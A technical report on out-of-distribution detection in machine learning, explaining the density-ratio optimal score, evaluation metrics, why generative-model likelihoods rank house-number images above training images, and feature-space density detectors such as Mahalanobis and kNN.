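# Density ratios and energy scores in out-of-distribution detection, and whether adding an outlier density improves detectors

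## The detection problem and the best possible score

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the distribution that produced the model's training data. A model returns an output for any input of the right format, but when the input is unlike anything in the training set, the output can be badly wrong without looking unusual. A detector is a separate procedure that gives each input a numerical score and flags the inputs that score too low. In statistical theory, the best score is the probability density of the training distribution divided by that of the outlier distribution. Nobody knows the outlier density in advance, so every practical method relies on an assumption about it, a model of it or examples to learn from. Researchers disagree about which of these works best and about whether estimating the outlier density improves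 an existing detector.

The concern predates deep learning. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, identified novel input data as an important source of errors in neural networks in routine use, and demonstrated a quantitative measure of novelty on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a medical example. If a patient has a disease that an automated diagnosis system was not trained on, the system should signal that it cannot identify the disease, because confidently labelling it as a known one could lead to a fatal choice of treatment.

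### A house number among ten kinds of object

A common test case uses two public image collections. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs. Suppose an engineer trains a classifier on CIFAR-10 and then gives it an SVHN picture of the number 7. The network computes one raw output, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the ten logits into probabilities that sum to one. Because no class stands for "something else", all the probability goes to the ten object classes, and the system reports the most probable one as the label. A detector's job is to flag the 7 before anyone acts on that label.

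The training data come from the in-distribution (ID), whose density at an input x is p_in(x). Outliers, or out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, come from some other distribution with density p_out(x). A density measures how tightly probability is packed around a point. Its integral over a region is a probability, but its value at a point is not and can exceed one.

In the OOD literature, "outlier" usually means a draw from the other distribution, whether or not its value would be rare under p_in, and this report uses the word that way from here on. Statistics has a narrower use, which Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) illustrate with cats in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*. If the normal distribution is cats, a dog is an anomaly, because a different process produced it. A cat of a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier in the narrow sense, an unlikely draw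 from the same distribution. A new breed of cat is a novelty. Ruff and colleagues then drop these distinctions because the methods for all three are essentially the same. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, still separate rare values from draws from another distribution. They regard a low p_in(x) as a sound test for rare values but a poor tool for telling two distributions apart.

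Researchers also sort outliers by how closely they resemble the training data. For a CIFAR-10 model, Bitterwolf and colleagues count noise and unrelated tasks such as SVHN as far OOD, and CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small photographs in a hundred other categories, as near OOD. Whether a dataset is near or far depends on the training set. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) treats CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection as near, and SVHN and the handwritten digits of MNIST as far. Near outliers are generally harder to detect, though a method's rank on one kind can predict its rank on the other. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) ranked fourteen methods of estimating a model's uncertainty by how well they detect outliers to CIFAR-10, and the near and far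 rankings had a correlation of 0.92. On a dataset of faces labelled with apparent ages, the correlation was 0.74.

### Thresholds and the two usual metrics

Higher scores indicate that an input is more in-distribution. The detector accepts inputs that score above a chosen threshold and flags the rest. Flagging an in-distribution input is a false alarm, and accepting an outlier is a miss. Raising the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

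FPR95 is the share of outliers that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. The name stands for "false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%", with in-distribution as the positive class. Lower is better, and a detector that accepted 95% of all inputs at random would have an FPR95 of 95%.

AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of in-distribution inputs accepted against the share of outliers accepted at every possible threshold. This area equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores above a random outlier. Bitterwolf and colleagues write it as an average over such pairs, counting a correctly ordered pair as one, a tie as a half and a wrongly ordered pair as zero. Chance gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives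 100%. An AUROC below 50% means the score tends to rank outliers above in-distribution inputs.

Papers differ on which class they call positive, which can change the reported numbers. Bitterwolf and colleagues use the convention above. Paplhám and colleagues treat outliers as positive, so their score rises for outliers and their ratio is inverted to p_out(x)/p_in(x). *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also inverts the ratio. AUROC stays the same if the score changes sign along with the labels, because the same pairs stay correctly ordered. The false positive rate at 95% can change, however, because under the reversed convention the evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of outliers, then counts the in-distribution inputs it wrongly flags. This measures a different point on the curve, so two papers can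 report very different figures for the same detector under almost the same metric name.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed how best to choose between two fully specified distributions given an observation. Applied to detection, their lemma implies that among all rules that accept at least 95% of in-distribution inputs, the rule that accepts x whenever p_in(x)/p_out(x) is above a suitable threshold accepts the smallest share of outliers. The same holds for any other percentage.

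The proof is short. Let R be the region of inputs where p_in(x) ≥ t·p_out(x), with the positive number t chosen so that R holds exactly 95% of the in-distribution probability. Let S be the region that some rival rule accepts, and suppose that it holds 95% or more. Now consider the quantity p_in(x) − t·p_out(x). It is zero or positive everywhere inside R and negative everywhere outside it. To get from R to S, one removes some points where the quantity is at least zero and adds some points where it is negative, so the total over S cannot exceed the total over R:

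P_in(R) − t·P_out(R) ≥ P_in(S) − t·P_out(S)

Here P_in and P_out are the probabilities of a whole region. Moving the terms around gives

t·[P_out(S) − P_out(R)] ≥ P_in(S) − P_in(R) ≥ 0

The last step holds because S contains at least as much in-distribution probability as R. Since t is positive, P_out(S) is at least P_out(R), so the rival accepts at least as many outliers as the ratio rule.

Accepting a region of inputs covers part of the training distribution but also admits some outliers, and the ratio is the coverage gained per unit of outlier probability admitted. Accepting the regions with the highest ratio first therefore reaches 95% coverage with the fewest outliers. If a sizeable share of inputs have the same ratio, there may be no threshold that gives exactly 95% coverage, but randomly accepting some of the inputs at the threshold fixes this. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed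 Classification* (2025) gives the argument in general notation, for a different application, and proves that the optimal region is unique.

Because the ratio is the best score at every acceptance rate, its ROC curve is never below another score's, and the area under it is the largest possible. Zhang and Wischik make this point about AUROC. Paplhám and colleagues extend it to the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, since the ROC curve determines both metrics. However, the ratio is optimal only for a particular pair of distributions. If the outliers are X-ray images instead of house numbers, p_out changes, and the best score usually changes too.

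### The Bayesian form

The same ratio appears if one asks how probable it is that an input is an outlier. Suppose that a fraction α of all incoming inputs are outliers. Bayes' rule gives

P(outlier | x) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α) · p_in(x)/p_out(x))

The input enters this expression only through the ratio p_in/p_out. The probability falls as the ratio rises, so a rule such as "flag anything that is more than 30% likely to be an outlier" is equivalent to a threshold on the ratio. The fraction α and the costs of the two errors change the threshold but not the order of the inputs. Around the time of Bishop's paper, Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, applied this form to fault monitoring for the large ground antennas that track spacecraft. Smyth combined a model of the input density with a classifier of known conditions, and used prior estimates of how often data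 of known and unknown origin would occur.

### Why increasing transformations change nothing

The ratio and the Bayesian probability (with its sign reversed, so that higher means more in-distribution) are different functions with the same AUROC and the same FPR95. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove more generally that two scores have equal AUROC for every possible pair of distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other, and that two such scores also have the same false positive rate at any true positive rate. AUROC stays the same because it depends only on which of two inputs scores higher, and a strictly increasing function preserves every such comparison. For FPR95, the threshold changes along with the scores. If a threshold of 2 accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, then after cubing every score, a threshold of 8 accepts the same in-distribution inputs and the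 same outliers.

Many detectors that look different are therefore equivalent under these metrics. The ratio, its logarithm log p_in(x) − log p_out(x), and the fraction p_in/(p_in + λ·p_out) for any positive λ all rank inputs the same way. A binary classifier trained to tell in-distribution inputs from outliers estimates this fraction, with λ equal to the ratio of outliers to in-distribution inputs in its training data. Because the ranking is the same for any λ, an engineer can train the classifier without knowing how common outliers will be in deployment.

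*Novelty Detection with GAN* (Kliger and Fleishman, 2018), drawing on earlier work by Blanchard and colleagues, explains that a sample of outliers contaminated with ordinary training-type data leads to the same optimal detector as a clean one if the densities are known exactly. If a fraction π of the sample is truly novel, dividing the density of the mixture by p_in gives π·p_out/p_in + (1 − π), which is an increasing function of p_out/p_in. With finite data, however, the difference between the mixture and p_in becomes harder to measure as π shrinks.

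The invariance applies only to the final score, not to the scores that are combined to produce it. For example, suppose a detector adds two scores, which are 1 and 4 for input A and 3 and 1 for input B. The sums are 5 and 4, so A ranks higher. Doubling the first score would not change the ranking if that score were used alone, but here it changes the sums to 6 and 7, so B ranks higher. Anyone who adds an outlier term to an existing detector therefore has to choose the relative weight of the two terms, and this choice affects the error rates.

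### A worked example with two Gaussians

Zhang and Wischik use two normal distributions to show how far the density and the ratio can diverge. Let p_in have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let p_out have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The outliers are then concentrated near the middle of the training data.

If the score is the density of the training data, the rule that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs accepts everything within 1.96 of zero, because the standard normal density is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. That distance is more than nineteen standard deviations of the outlier distribution, so the rule also accepts practically all the outliers, and FPR95 is about 100%.

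Now take the ratio. Dividing the two normal densities gives

p_in(x)/p_out(x) = 0.1 · exp(49.5·x²)

This ratio is lowest at zero, where it equals 0.1, and rises steeply on both sides, passing 1 at a distance of about 0.216. A low ratio marks an outlier, so the detector should flag inputs close to zero. To keep 95% of in-distribution inputs, it can flag only the 5% within about 0.063 of zero. That distance is 0.63 standard deviations of the outlier distribution, so about 53% of outliers fall beyond it and FPR95 is about 53%.

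| Score | Accepts, at 95% of in-distribution inputs | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_in | inputs within 1.96 of zero | about 100% | 6% |
| p_in/p_out | inputs more than 0.063 from zero | 53% | 94% |

The two scores rank the inputs in opposite orders, so their AUROC values add up to 100%. The density does far worse than chance here, and reversing its ranking would give the optimal detector. We can't learn this from the training data, because whether reversal helps depends entirely on where the outliers lie.

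The optimal detector still misses more than half of the outliers. By the lemma, no other score can do better for this pair of distributions, and more training data wouldn't help, because the distributions overlap and an input at 0.02 could have come from either. A detector with a high FPR95 therefore isn't necessarily bad, and a benchmark figure is hard to interpret without some idea of the best attainable one. The threshold also has a large effect. If the operator accepts losing about 17% of in-distribution inputs instead of 5%, the detector can flag everything within 0.216 of zero, where the ratio is below 1, and miss only 3% of the outliers. The detector's AUROC is 94%, despite its poor FPR95.

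The false positive rate in this example also depends on which class is treated as positive. If the outliers are the positives, the detector must catch 95% of them, so it must flag every input within 0.196 of zero. That region holds 15.5% of in-distribution inputs, which makes the false positive rate 15.5%. If the in-distribution inputs are the positives, the same score on the same data gives a false positive rate of 53%.

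In the Bayesian formula, the probability that an input is an outlier also depends on how common outliers are. At zero, where the evidence for an outlier is strongest, the ratio is 0.1. If half of all inputs are outliers, an input at zero is an outlier with probability 91%. If one input in a hundred is an outlier, the probability is only 9%, so most of the inputs flagged there are false alarms. AUROC and FPR95 do not reflect this difference, because each treats the two classes separately, regardless of how common outliers are.

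### Bishop's uniform outliers

Bishop treated detection as a choice between p_in and a second distribution, and proposed a constant as the default for the second. Zhang and Wischik describe the intuition as an outlier distribution spread over a large area. If p_out(x) has the same value c everywhere, the ratio is p_in(x)/c. Dividing by c doesn't change the order of the scores, so thresholding the ratio is equivalent to thresholding p_in. Under this assumption, the density of the training data is the optimal score, and a detector needs no model of outliers.

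Statisticians had earlier derived the same detector without mentioning outliers. Ruff and colleagues define the density level set as the smallest region, by volume, that contains at least a chosen share of the data, say 95%. For a standard normal distribution, that region is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. If outliers are uniformly distributed, the probability that one falls in a region is proportional to the region's volume. The smallest region that holds 95% of the data therefore admits the fewest outliers, which makes it the Neyman–Pearson solution with a constant denominator.

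Many methods therefore assume a constant outlier density without stating it. Kliger and Fleishman point out that declaring everything below a density threshold novel is equivalent to assuming that novelties are uniformly distributed. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) finds the assumption implicit in two classic detectors. Kernel density estimation builds a density by placing a small bump on each training example, and the one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the training data. Ruff and colleagues call the uniform distribution a default uninformative prior. Under this prior, outliers are equally likely anywhere in the data space, with no modes, or regions where they concentrate. A factory engineer who knows the three ways in which a machine usually breaks has reason to choose a different prior. Ruff and colleagues note that a more informed prior can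 improve detection if it is faithful to the true outliers.

How well the density works depends on how closely the assumption holds. If the training distribution remains standard normal but the outliers are spread evenly between −10 and 10, the density rule accepts everything within 1.96 of zero, as before. It now accepts only 19.6% of the outliers, which is the best possible result. The ratio rule built for the narrow Gaussian would accept over 99% of them, so a wrong guess about p_out can make a detector much worse.

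The assumption is hard to believe for images. A CIFAR-10 picture is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at 32 by 32 pixels, and a uniform draw from that space looks like coloured static. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the true density p_in ranks inputs in exactly the same order as an ideal classifier trained to separate the training images from such static. They doubt that this classifier would be much use on photographs of other things, and think this partly explains why density scores from generative models have worked less well than hoped on images.

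The meaning of "uniform" also depends on the choice of coordinates. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) starts from the rule for changing variables. A reversible function f that re-expresses the data divides the density at each point by the factor by which f stretches space there (the Jacobian determinant of f). In the Gaussian example, replacing each x with the share of the standard normal distribution below it spreads the training inputs evenly between 0 and 1. Their density is then 1 everywhere, so density can no longer rank inputs, even though the data contain the same information. The ratio is unaffected because both densities are divided by the same factor. Using p_in alone therefore means choosing p_out implicitly through the representation, and a uniform distribution over pixel values is a different assumption from a uniform distribution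 over a network's internal features.

Researchers still rely on Bishop's step. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses it to justify a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the centre of the nearest class, adjusted for the features' spread in each direction. The paper assumes that the features of each class are normally distributed with a common covariance and that outliers have a constant density in the region of interest, and it concludes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma that the distance is optimal. This conclusion is slightly too strong even under both assumptions, because the density of the training data is a sum over all classes, while the score uses only the nearest one. Suppose two equally common classes lie on a line, with centres at −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1. The points 0 and 2 are both at distance 1 from their nearest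 centre and get the same score, yet the density at 0 is about twice the density at 2. The approximation improves when the classes lie far apart. A larger question is whether real outliers have a constant density in that feature space, which the lemma cannot establish.

### The unknown denominator

The formal statement of the task and its practical form differ in what is known about p_out. Paplhám and colleagues, who describe detection as it is set up in benchmarks, assume that both densities are unknown but that samples from both are available, which makes the problem ordinary binary classification. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe the position of someone about to deploy a model, who has no information about the outliers that will arrive. They may have a substitute collection for training, but they cannot assume it is related to those outliers.

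Out-of-distribution detection has no solution without some assumption about the outliers. Whatever region a detector accepts, outliers could fall entirely inside it, and the detector's FPR95 on those outliers would be 100%. Le Lan and Dinh cite a stronger result, published at about the same time as their own, that no test can distinguish a given distribution from an unspecified outlier distribution better than chance. Every working detector therefore contains a substitute for the outlier distribution p_out, which its designers chose openly or inherited from their method. Zhang and Wischik call this substitute an OOD proxy, and they show that many detectors with different motivations amount to a ratio with some such proxy in the denominator.

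Four approaches dominate the literature. Some researchers estimate only the density of the training data, in pixels or in a network's features, and hold that this is enough. Others compute a score from the logits of an already trained classifier, mainly the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. A third approach fits a separate model to the outliers, or to something meant to resemble them, and divides the training density by that model's density. The fourth trains a binary classifier (a discriminator) to separate the training data from auxiliary outliers, such as web images or Wikipedia text, and obtains the ratio from its output without estimating either density.

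## The view that the density of the training data is enough

The oldest of the four approaches estimates p_in and flags inputs where it is low. It needs only the training set, so nobody has to collect examples of faults that haven't happened yet or guess what an attacker will try. A wrong guess can make detection worse. For example, the ratio rule built for a narrow cluster of outliers did far worse than the density once the outliers were spread out. Low density is also close to what people ordinarily mean by "unusual", and it is plausibly linked to error, because a classifier has little basis for a decision where it has seen few examples.

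By the late 2010s, the approach looked especially promising for images. A density must integrate to one, so a model that raises the density around the training images must lower it elsewhere. Generative models, which learn a distribution and can draw new examples from it, were also producing convincing images, and this suggested that they had learned p_in well. The density such a model gives to an input is called the input's likelihood.

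### Higher likelihoods for house numbers

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the approach on pairs of image collections. Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is a reversible network f that turns an image x into a list of numbers z of the same length, which training pushes towards a standard normal distribution. The rule for changing variables then gives the likelihood exactly:

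log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the normal density at z, and the second measures how much the network stretches space around x. The researchers trained Glow on one collection of images, then computed likelihoods for held-out images from that collection and for images from another. They reported bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density.

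| Training set | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST (digits) | 1.833 |

The model trained on animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to house numbers. The average difference was 1.075 bits per value, or about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

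The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods sits to the right of the CIFAR-10 one, so a few odd images don't explain the gap. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the gap throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have removed it. Averaging five separately trained models left it almost unchanged. The gap also appeared in PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and in a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it. However, the effect runs in only one direction, since Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than SVHN images.

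Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) later measured the failure with AUROC in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the outliers, likelihood scored 6.3% for a flow and 6.4% for a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. With the two datasets swapped, the scores were 98.7% and 99.6%.

### Outliers that vary less than the training data

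The simplest explanation is that SVHN pictures are plainer. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic around the mean image, which they took to be the same for both collections. They did this for a version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, and which also preferred SVHN in their experiments. The expected difference in log-likelihood between SVHN and CIFAR-10 then comes to

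(1/2σ²) · (12.3·a₁² + 6.5·a₂² + 14.5·a₃²)

Here σ² is the variance of the normal distribution for z, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ depend on the network's weights. The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variance, summed over the image, exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel. Since every term is a square times a positive number, no choice of weights can make the difference negative. The researchers acknowledge that the approximation is crude, but it implies that shrinking the variance of any image collection should raise its likelihood. They tested this by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, and the likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN rose. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

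Zhang and Wischik conclude that outliers can have a higher expected log-density than in-distribution data without any paradox, and that explaining this needs no special theory of deep networks. In their example, p_in is a standard normal and the outlier distribution is narrower, with the same centre. The outliers' expected log-density under p_in is higher than that of in-distribution data by (1 − ε²)/2, where ε is the outliers' standard deviation. This follows from elementary probability and holds even if the density is estimated perfectly.

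In one dimension the gap is at most a half, but the gaps add up across independent dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions and outliers whose standard deviation is 0.9 instead of 1, the expected log-density of the outliers is about 292 higher (in natural logarithms) than that of in-distribution inputs, whose log-density has a standard deviation of only about 39. Practically every outlier then scores above practically every in-distribution input, and AUROC is close to zero. This failure doesn't require a neural network. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) shows on data that even a simple multivariate Gaussian model can mimic the failures of deep models.

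### Typicality

In the same example, the two groups almost never overlap. A standard normal draw lies at a distance from the centre close to the square root of the number of dimensions, here about 55, and this distance varies by less than one unit either way. The outliers lie about 50 from the centre, so the training data would contain essentially no points there, although the density is higher. This is because probability is density multiplied by volume, and in many dimensions the region near the centre has very little volume. Zhang and Wischik describe the mistake as confusing a lack of samples with a low density.

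Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built a detector on this observation. The typical set of a distribution contains the inputs whose log-density is close to the average log-density of the distribution's own samples. An input should therefore count as an outlier if its likelihood is unusually low or unusually high. For a batch of M inputs, their test computes

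| −(1/M) · Σ log p(x_m) − H |

where H is the average of −log p over the training set. It flags the batch if the result exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers repeatedly drew batches from held-out training-type data and chose a value that 99% of those batches would pass.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all SVHN batches of ten, but only 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. These figures support the explanation, but the improvement with batch size also shows how much the test gains from averaging. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) object in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that real inputs seldom arrive in batches that are entirely in-distribution or entirely out-of-distribution.

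The test failed on other pairs of datasets at any batch size. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even when each held 150 images. With Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR images peaked at nearly the same value as those of faces, and their average was closer to H than that of held-out faces. Typicality accounts for outliers with excessive likelihood, but no rule based on likelihood alone can separate two groups that have the same distribution of likelihoods.

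### Local pixel correlations in flows

Kirichenko and colleagues studied how flows come to assign high likelihoods to images of house numbers. Each layer of these networks hides part of the image and predicts it from the visible part. It then subtracts the prediction from the hidden values and multiplies the remainder by a scale factor. A larger factor increases the stretching term in the likelihood, but it also pushes z away from the centre of the normal distribution unless the remainder is small. Accurate predictions therefore lead to a high likelihood.

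In the standard design, the hidden and visible pixels alternate like the squares of a checkerboard. A layer can predict that a hidden pixel will resemble its neighbours, and this works for photographs of almost anything. It works best for large patches of one colour, which are common in SVHN. The researchers found a second shortcut, in which an early layer can store information about one half of the image in the other half, and a later layer can read it back. A flow trained only on clothing reconstructed half of a handwritten digit this way.

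To test the explanation, they made both shortcuts harder by forcing each layer's prediction through a narrow bottleneck. A flow trained on FashionMNIST then gave clothing higher likelihoods than MNIST digits, which reversed the original failure. The same change helped a flow trained on CelebA, but SVHN still scored slightly higher than the faces. These results are good evidence that the architecture matters, but it can't be the complete explanation, because PixelCNN, variational autoencoders and diffusion models have no such layers and fail in the same way.

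A short proof in the same paper shows why a flow's behaviour away from the training data depends so much on its architecture. Flows are trained by maximising the likelihood of a finite set of images. Suppose a model has a bounded density p. We can draw a ball around each training image, small enough that all the balls together hold at most half of the probability. We then leave p unchanged inside these balls and move all the remaining probability into tiny balls around any chosen outliers. The new density gives the training images the same likelihood as p, and we can make it arbitrarily high at the outliers by shrinking the balls around them. Both models score equally on the training objective, so the network's design determines the density away from the data.

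An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues weakens the claim that density methods assume nothing about outliers. They trained flows to give high likelihood to one dataset and low likelihood to another, and the flows learned to do so. The flows could therefore tell the two datasets apart, but ordinary training did not require them to.

### Changing the coordinates

The explanations so far concern how models estimate p_in or where outliers lie. Le Lan and Dinh argue that density would be an unreliable score even with a perfect model, because it depends on how we choose to represent the data. Their argument extends the change-of-variables rule from the previous section, and a small example shows how changing the representation affects a ranking.

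Let x be a brightness between 0 and 1, with p_in(x) = 2x and p_out(x) = 2(1 − x), so that in-distribution inputs tend to be bright and outliers dark. The two inputs to compare have brightness 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose another camera records z = x⁴ instead. The new scale carries the same information, since z determines x. The derivative of x⁴ is 4x³, so converting each density to the new scale means dividing its value at x by 4x³.

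| | x = 0.5 | x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| p_in on the original scale | 1 | 1.8 |
| p_in on the new scale | 2 | 0.62 |
| p_out on the original scale | 1 | 0.2 |
| p_out on the new scale | 2 | 0.069 |
| Ratio on either scale | 1 | 9 |

The input at 0.9 has the higher density on the original scale but the lower density on the new scale, where a detector that thresholds density would flag it first. Its density ratio is 9 on both scales because the factor 4x³ cancels.

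Le Lan and Dinh prove that for essentially any ranking of the inputs, some reversible change of coordinates makes the density agree with it. Typicality has the same problem, since it also uses only the density. Specifying the shape of the distribution doesn't help either. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier while leaving the overall distribution, such as a standard normal, unchanged. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives another worked example, in which a search for low-density signals fails after a change of variables.

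It is less clear whether this argument explains the SVHN result. Kamkari and colleagues object that it requires the two distributions to overlap, and they find it extremely plausible that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In that case the true p_in is zero at every house number in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh had already considered this possibility and pointed out that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images makes the densities positive everywhere. Even so, with very slight noise the true density at a house number would be minute compared with its value at a CIFAR-10 picture, at least in ordinary pixel coordinates. The coordinate argument proves that density doesn't guarantee correct detection, but it doesn't explain why models that work in pixels consistently assign higher density to plainer images.

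### High density in a thin region

Kamkari and colleagues offer an explanation for this direction. Images fill only a small part of pixel space, and near any given image they vary in a limited number of independent ways. That number is the local intrinsic dimension. For instance, a circle drawn on paper has dimension one at every point, although the paper has dimension two. Plainer images tend to have a lower local dimension.

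They illustrate the consequence with a model of two normal clusters in three dimensions. The main cluster has standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third, so it looks like a sheet. The other contains only a fraction δ of the probability and is thin in two directions, like a thread. Because the thread occupies so little volume, its density at the centre exceeds the sheet's whenever ε is smaller than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁸, the thread's density is about a hundred times higher, yet only about one in a million samples would come from it. A model can therefore give images of house numbers very high densities and never generate one.

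If the outliers had more dimensions than the training data, high density over their region would add up to a large probability, and the model would generate them. This is why the failure occurs for simple outliers but not for complex ones. The theory doesn't explain why a model would put a spike of density exactly where the images of house numbers are. For that, Kamkari and colleagues rely on the local correlations that Kirichenko and colleagues identified.

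They also argue that a generally poor fit doesn't explain the wrong rankings. In several cases, their models gave outliers higher likelihoods than the models' own generated images, even though a model's density is by construction the exact density of the images it generates.

The detector accepts an input only if both its likelihood and its estimated local dimension are high. It computes the dimension from the trained model, so it needs no outliers. The AUROC results for flows were as follows.

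| Training set | Outliers | Likelihood alone | Likelihood and dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.3% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 39.1% | 65.5% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 7.3% | 95.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 98.7% |

The improvement on SVHN is large, and the diffusion model improved by a similar amount, from 6.4% to 94.4%. These AUROC figures are somewhat inflated, because the detector has two thresholds, many pairs of thresholds give the same false positive rate, and the evaluation uses the best pair. An engineer without any outliers would have to choose a pair without knowing which was best. The modest result for CelebA also suggests that low dimension identifies only some kinds of outlier.

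### Density in a classifier's feature space

All of these experiments estimate density over pixels. Density can also be estimated over a classifier's features, the numbers in its last hidden layer from which it computes the logits. Training on labels encourages these features to reflect what an image shows rather than details that don't affect the class. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow on features from a network that had learned to classify ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, AUROC rose to 73%, and for flows trained on features of SVHN or CelebA it was close to 100%. The features had 1,792 dimensions, so a drastic reduction in size can't explain the improvement. However, the ImageNet network had learned from a far wider range of pictures than CIFAR-10, so the test is less strict than one that uses the training set alone.

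Two popular post-hoc detectors also estimate density in feature space, though neither looks like a density at first sight. Lin and Gu (2023), in *FLatS*, give the derivations. For the Mahalanobis score, let z be the feature vector of an input, with m numbers, and suppose that the features of class c follow a normal distribution with mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. Then

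log p(z | c) = −½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) − ½ log det Σ − (m/2) log 2π

The product (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) is the squared Mahalanobis distance from z to the class centre. The other two terms are the same for every input and every class, so ranking inputs by closeness to the nearest centre gives the same order as ranking them by their highest class density. This score estimates p_in, up to the nearest-class approximation noted earlier.

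The kNN score makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It first divides each feature vector by its length, which places all inputs on a sphere of radius one. Let r be the distance from a new input to its k-th nearest neighbour among n training examples. Here is how the density follows from r:

1. A ball of radius r around the input contains k of the n training examples, so its probability is about k/n.
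2. The surface of a sphere in m-dimensional space has m − 1 dimensions. The part of the surface inside a small ball therefore has a volume of about V·r^(m−1), where V is the volume of a unit ball in m − 1 dimensions.
3. Density is probability divided by volume, so p_in is about k / (n·V·r^(m−1)).

Taking logarithms gives

log p_in = −(m − 1) log r + log(k / (n·V))

The last term is a constant. The estimated density falls steeply as r grows. With 101 features, doubling r divides it by 2¹⁰⁰. The estimate is accurate when n is large, k is small compared with n, and the density hardly changes within the ball. The exponent is correct only if the features spread in every direction on the sphere. If they lie near a surface with fewer dimensions, it should be smaller. A wrong exponent doesn't affect the ranking when r is the only score and the dimension is the same everywhere, but it matters when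 someone adds the estimate to another score.

The kNN and Mahalanobis scores both worked well on the language tasks that Lin and Gu tested, where a model classifies what a user is asking for and outliers are requests of an unknown kind. On the ROSTD dataset, both had an AUROC of 99.7%, compared with 76.5% for the energy score, which uses the logits. On CLINC150, all three were between 96% and 98%. Estimates of p_in alone can thus be strong detectors when the coordinates suit the task, though their lead over the energy score varies greatly between datasets.

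### Densities from a latent diffusion model

The Mahalanobis and kNN scores are simple density estimates. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) ask whether a much more powerful density model would do better in feature space. They start from Bishop's result that density is the best score when outliers are uniform, and conclude that density is optimal in any representation where outliers are uniform. They hypothesise that such a representation always exists, but leave the proof to future work.

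The hypothesis is plausible, but it would not remove the need to know the outliers. Le Lan and Dinh describe a standard construction that makes almost any distribution uniform. To make p_out uniform, the construction must stretch space at each point by a factor of p_out(x). This divides the training density by the same factor, so its value in the new coordinates is p_in(x)/p_out(x). In the brightness example, the new coordinate is 1 − (1 − x)², and the training density becomes x/(1 − x), which is 1 at x = 0.5 and 9 at x = 0.9. These are the ratios in the table above. Density is optimal in this representation because it equals the density ratio, but building the representation requires p_out.

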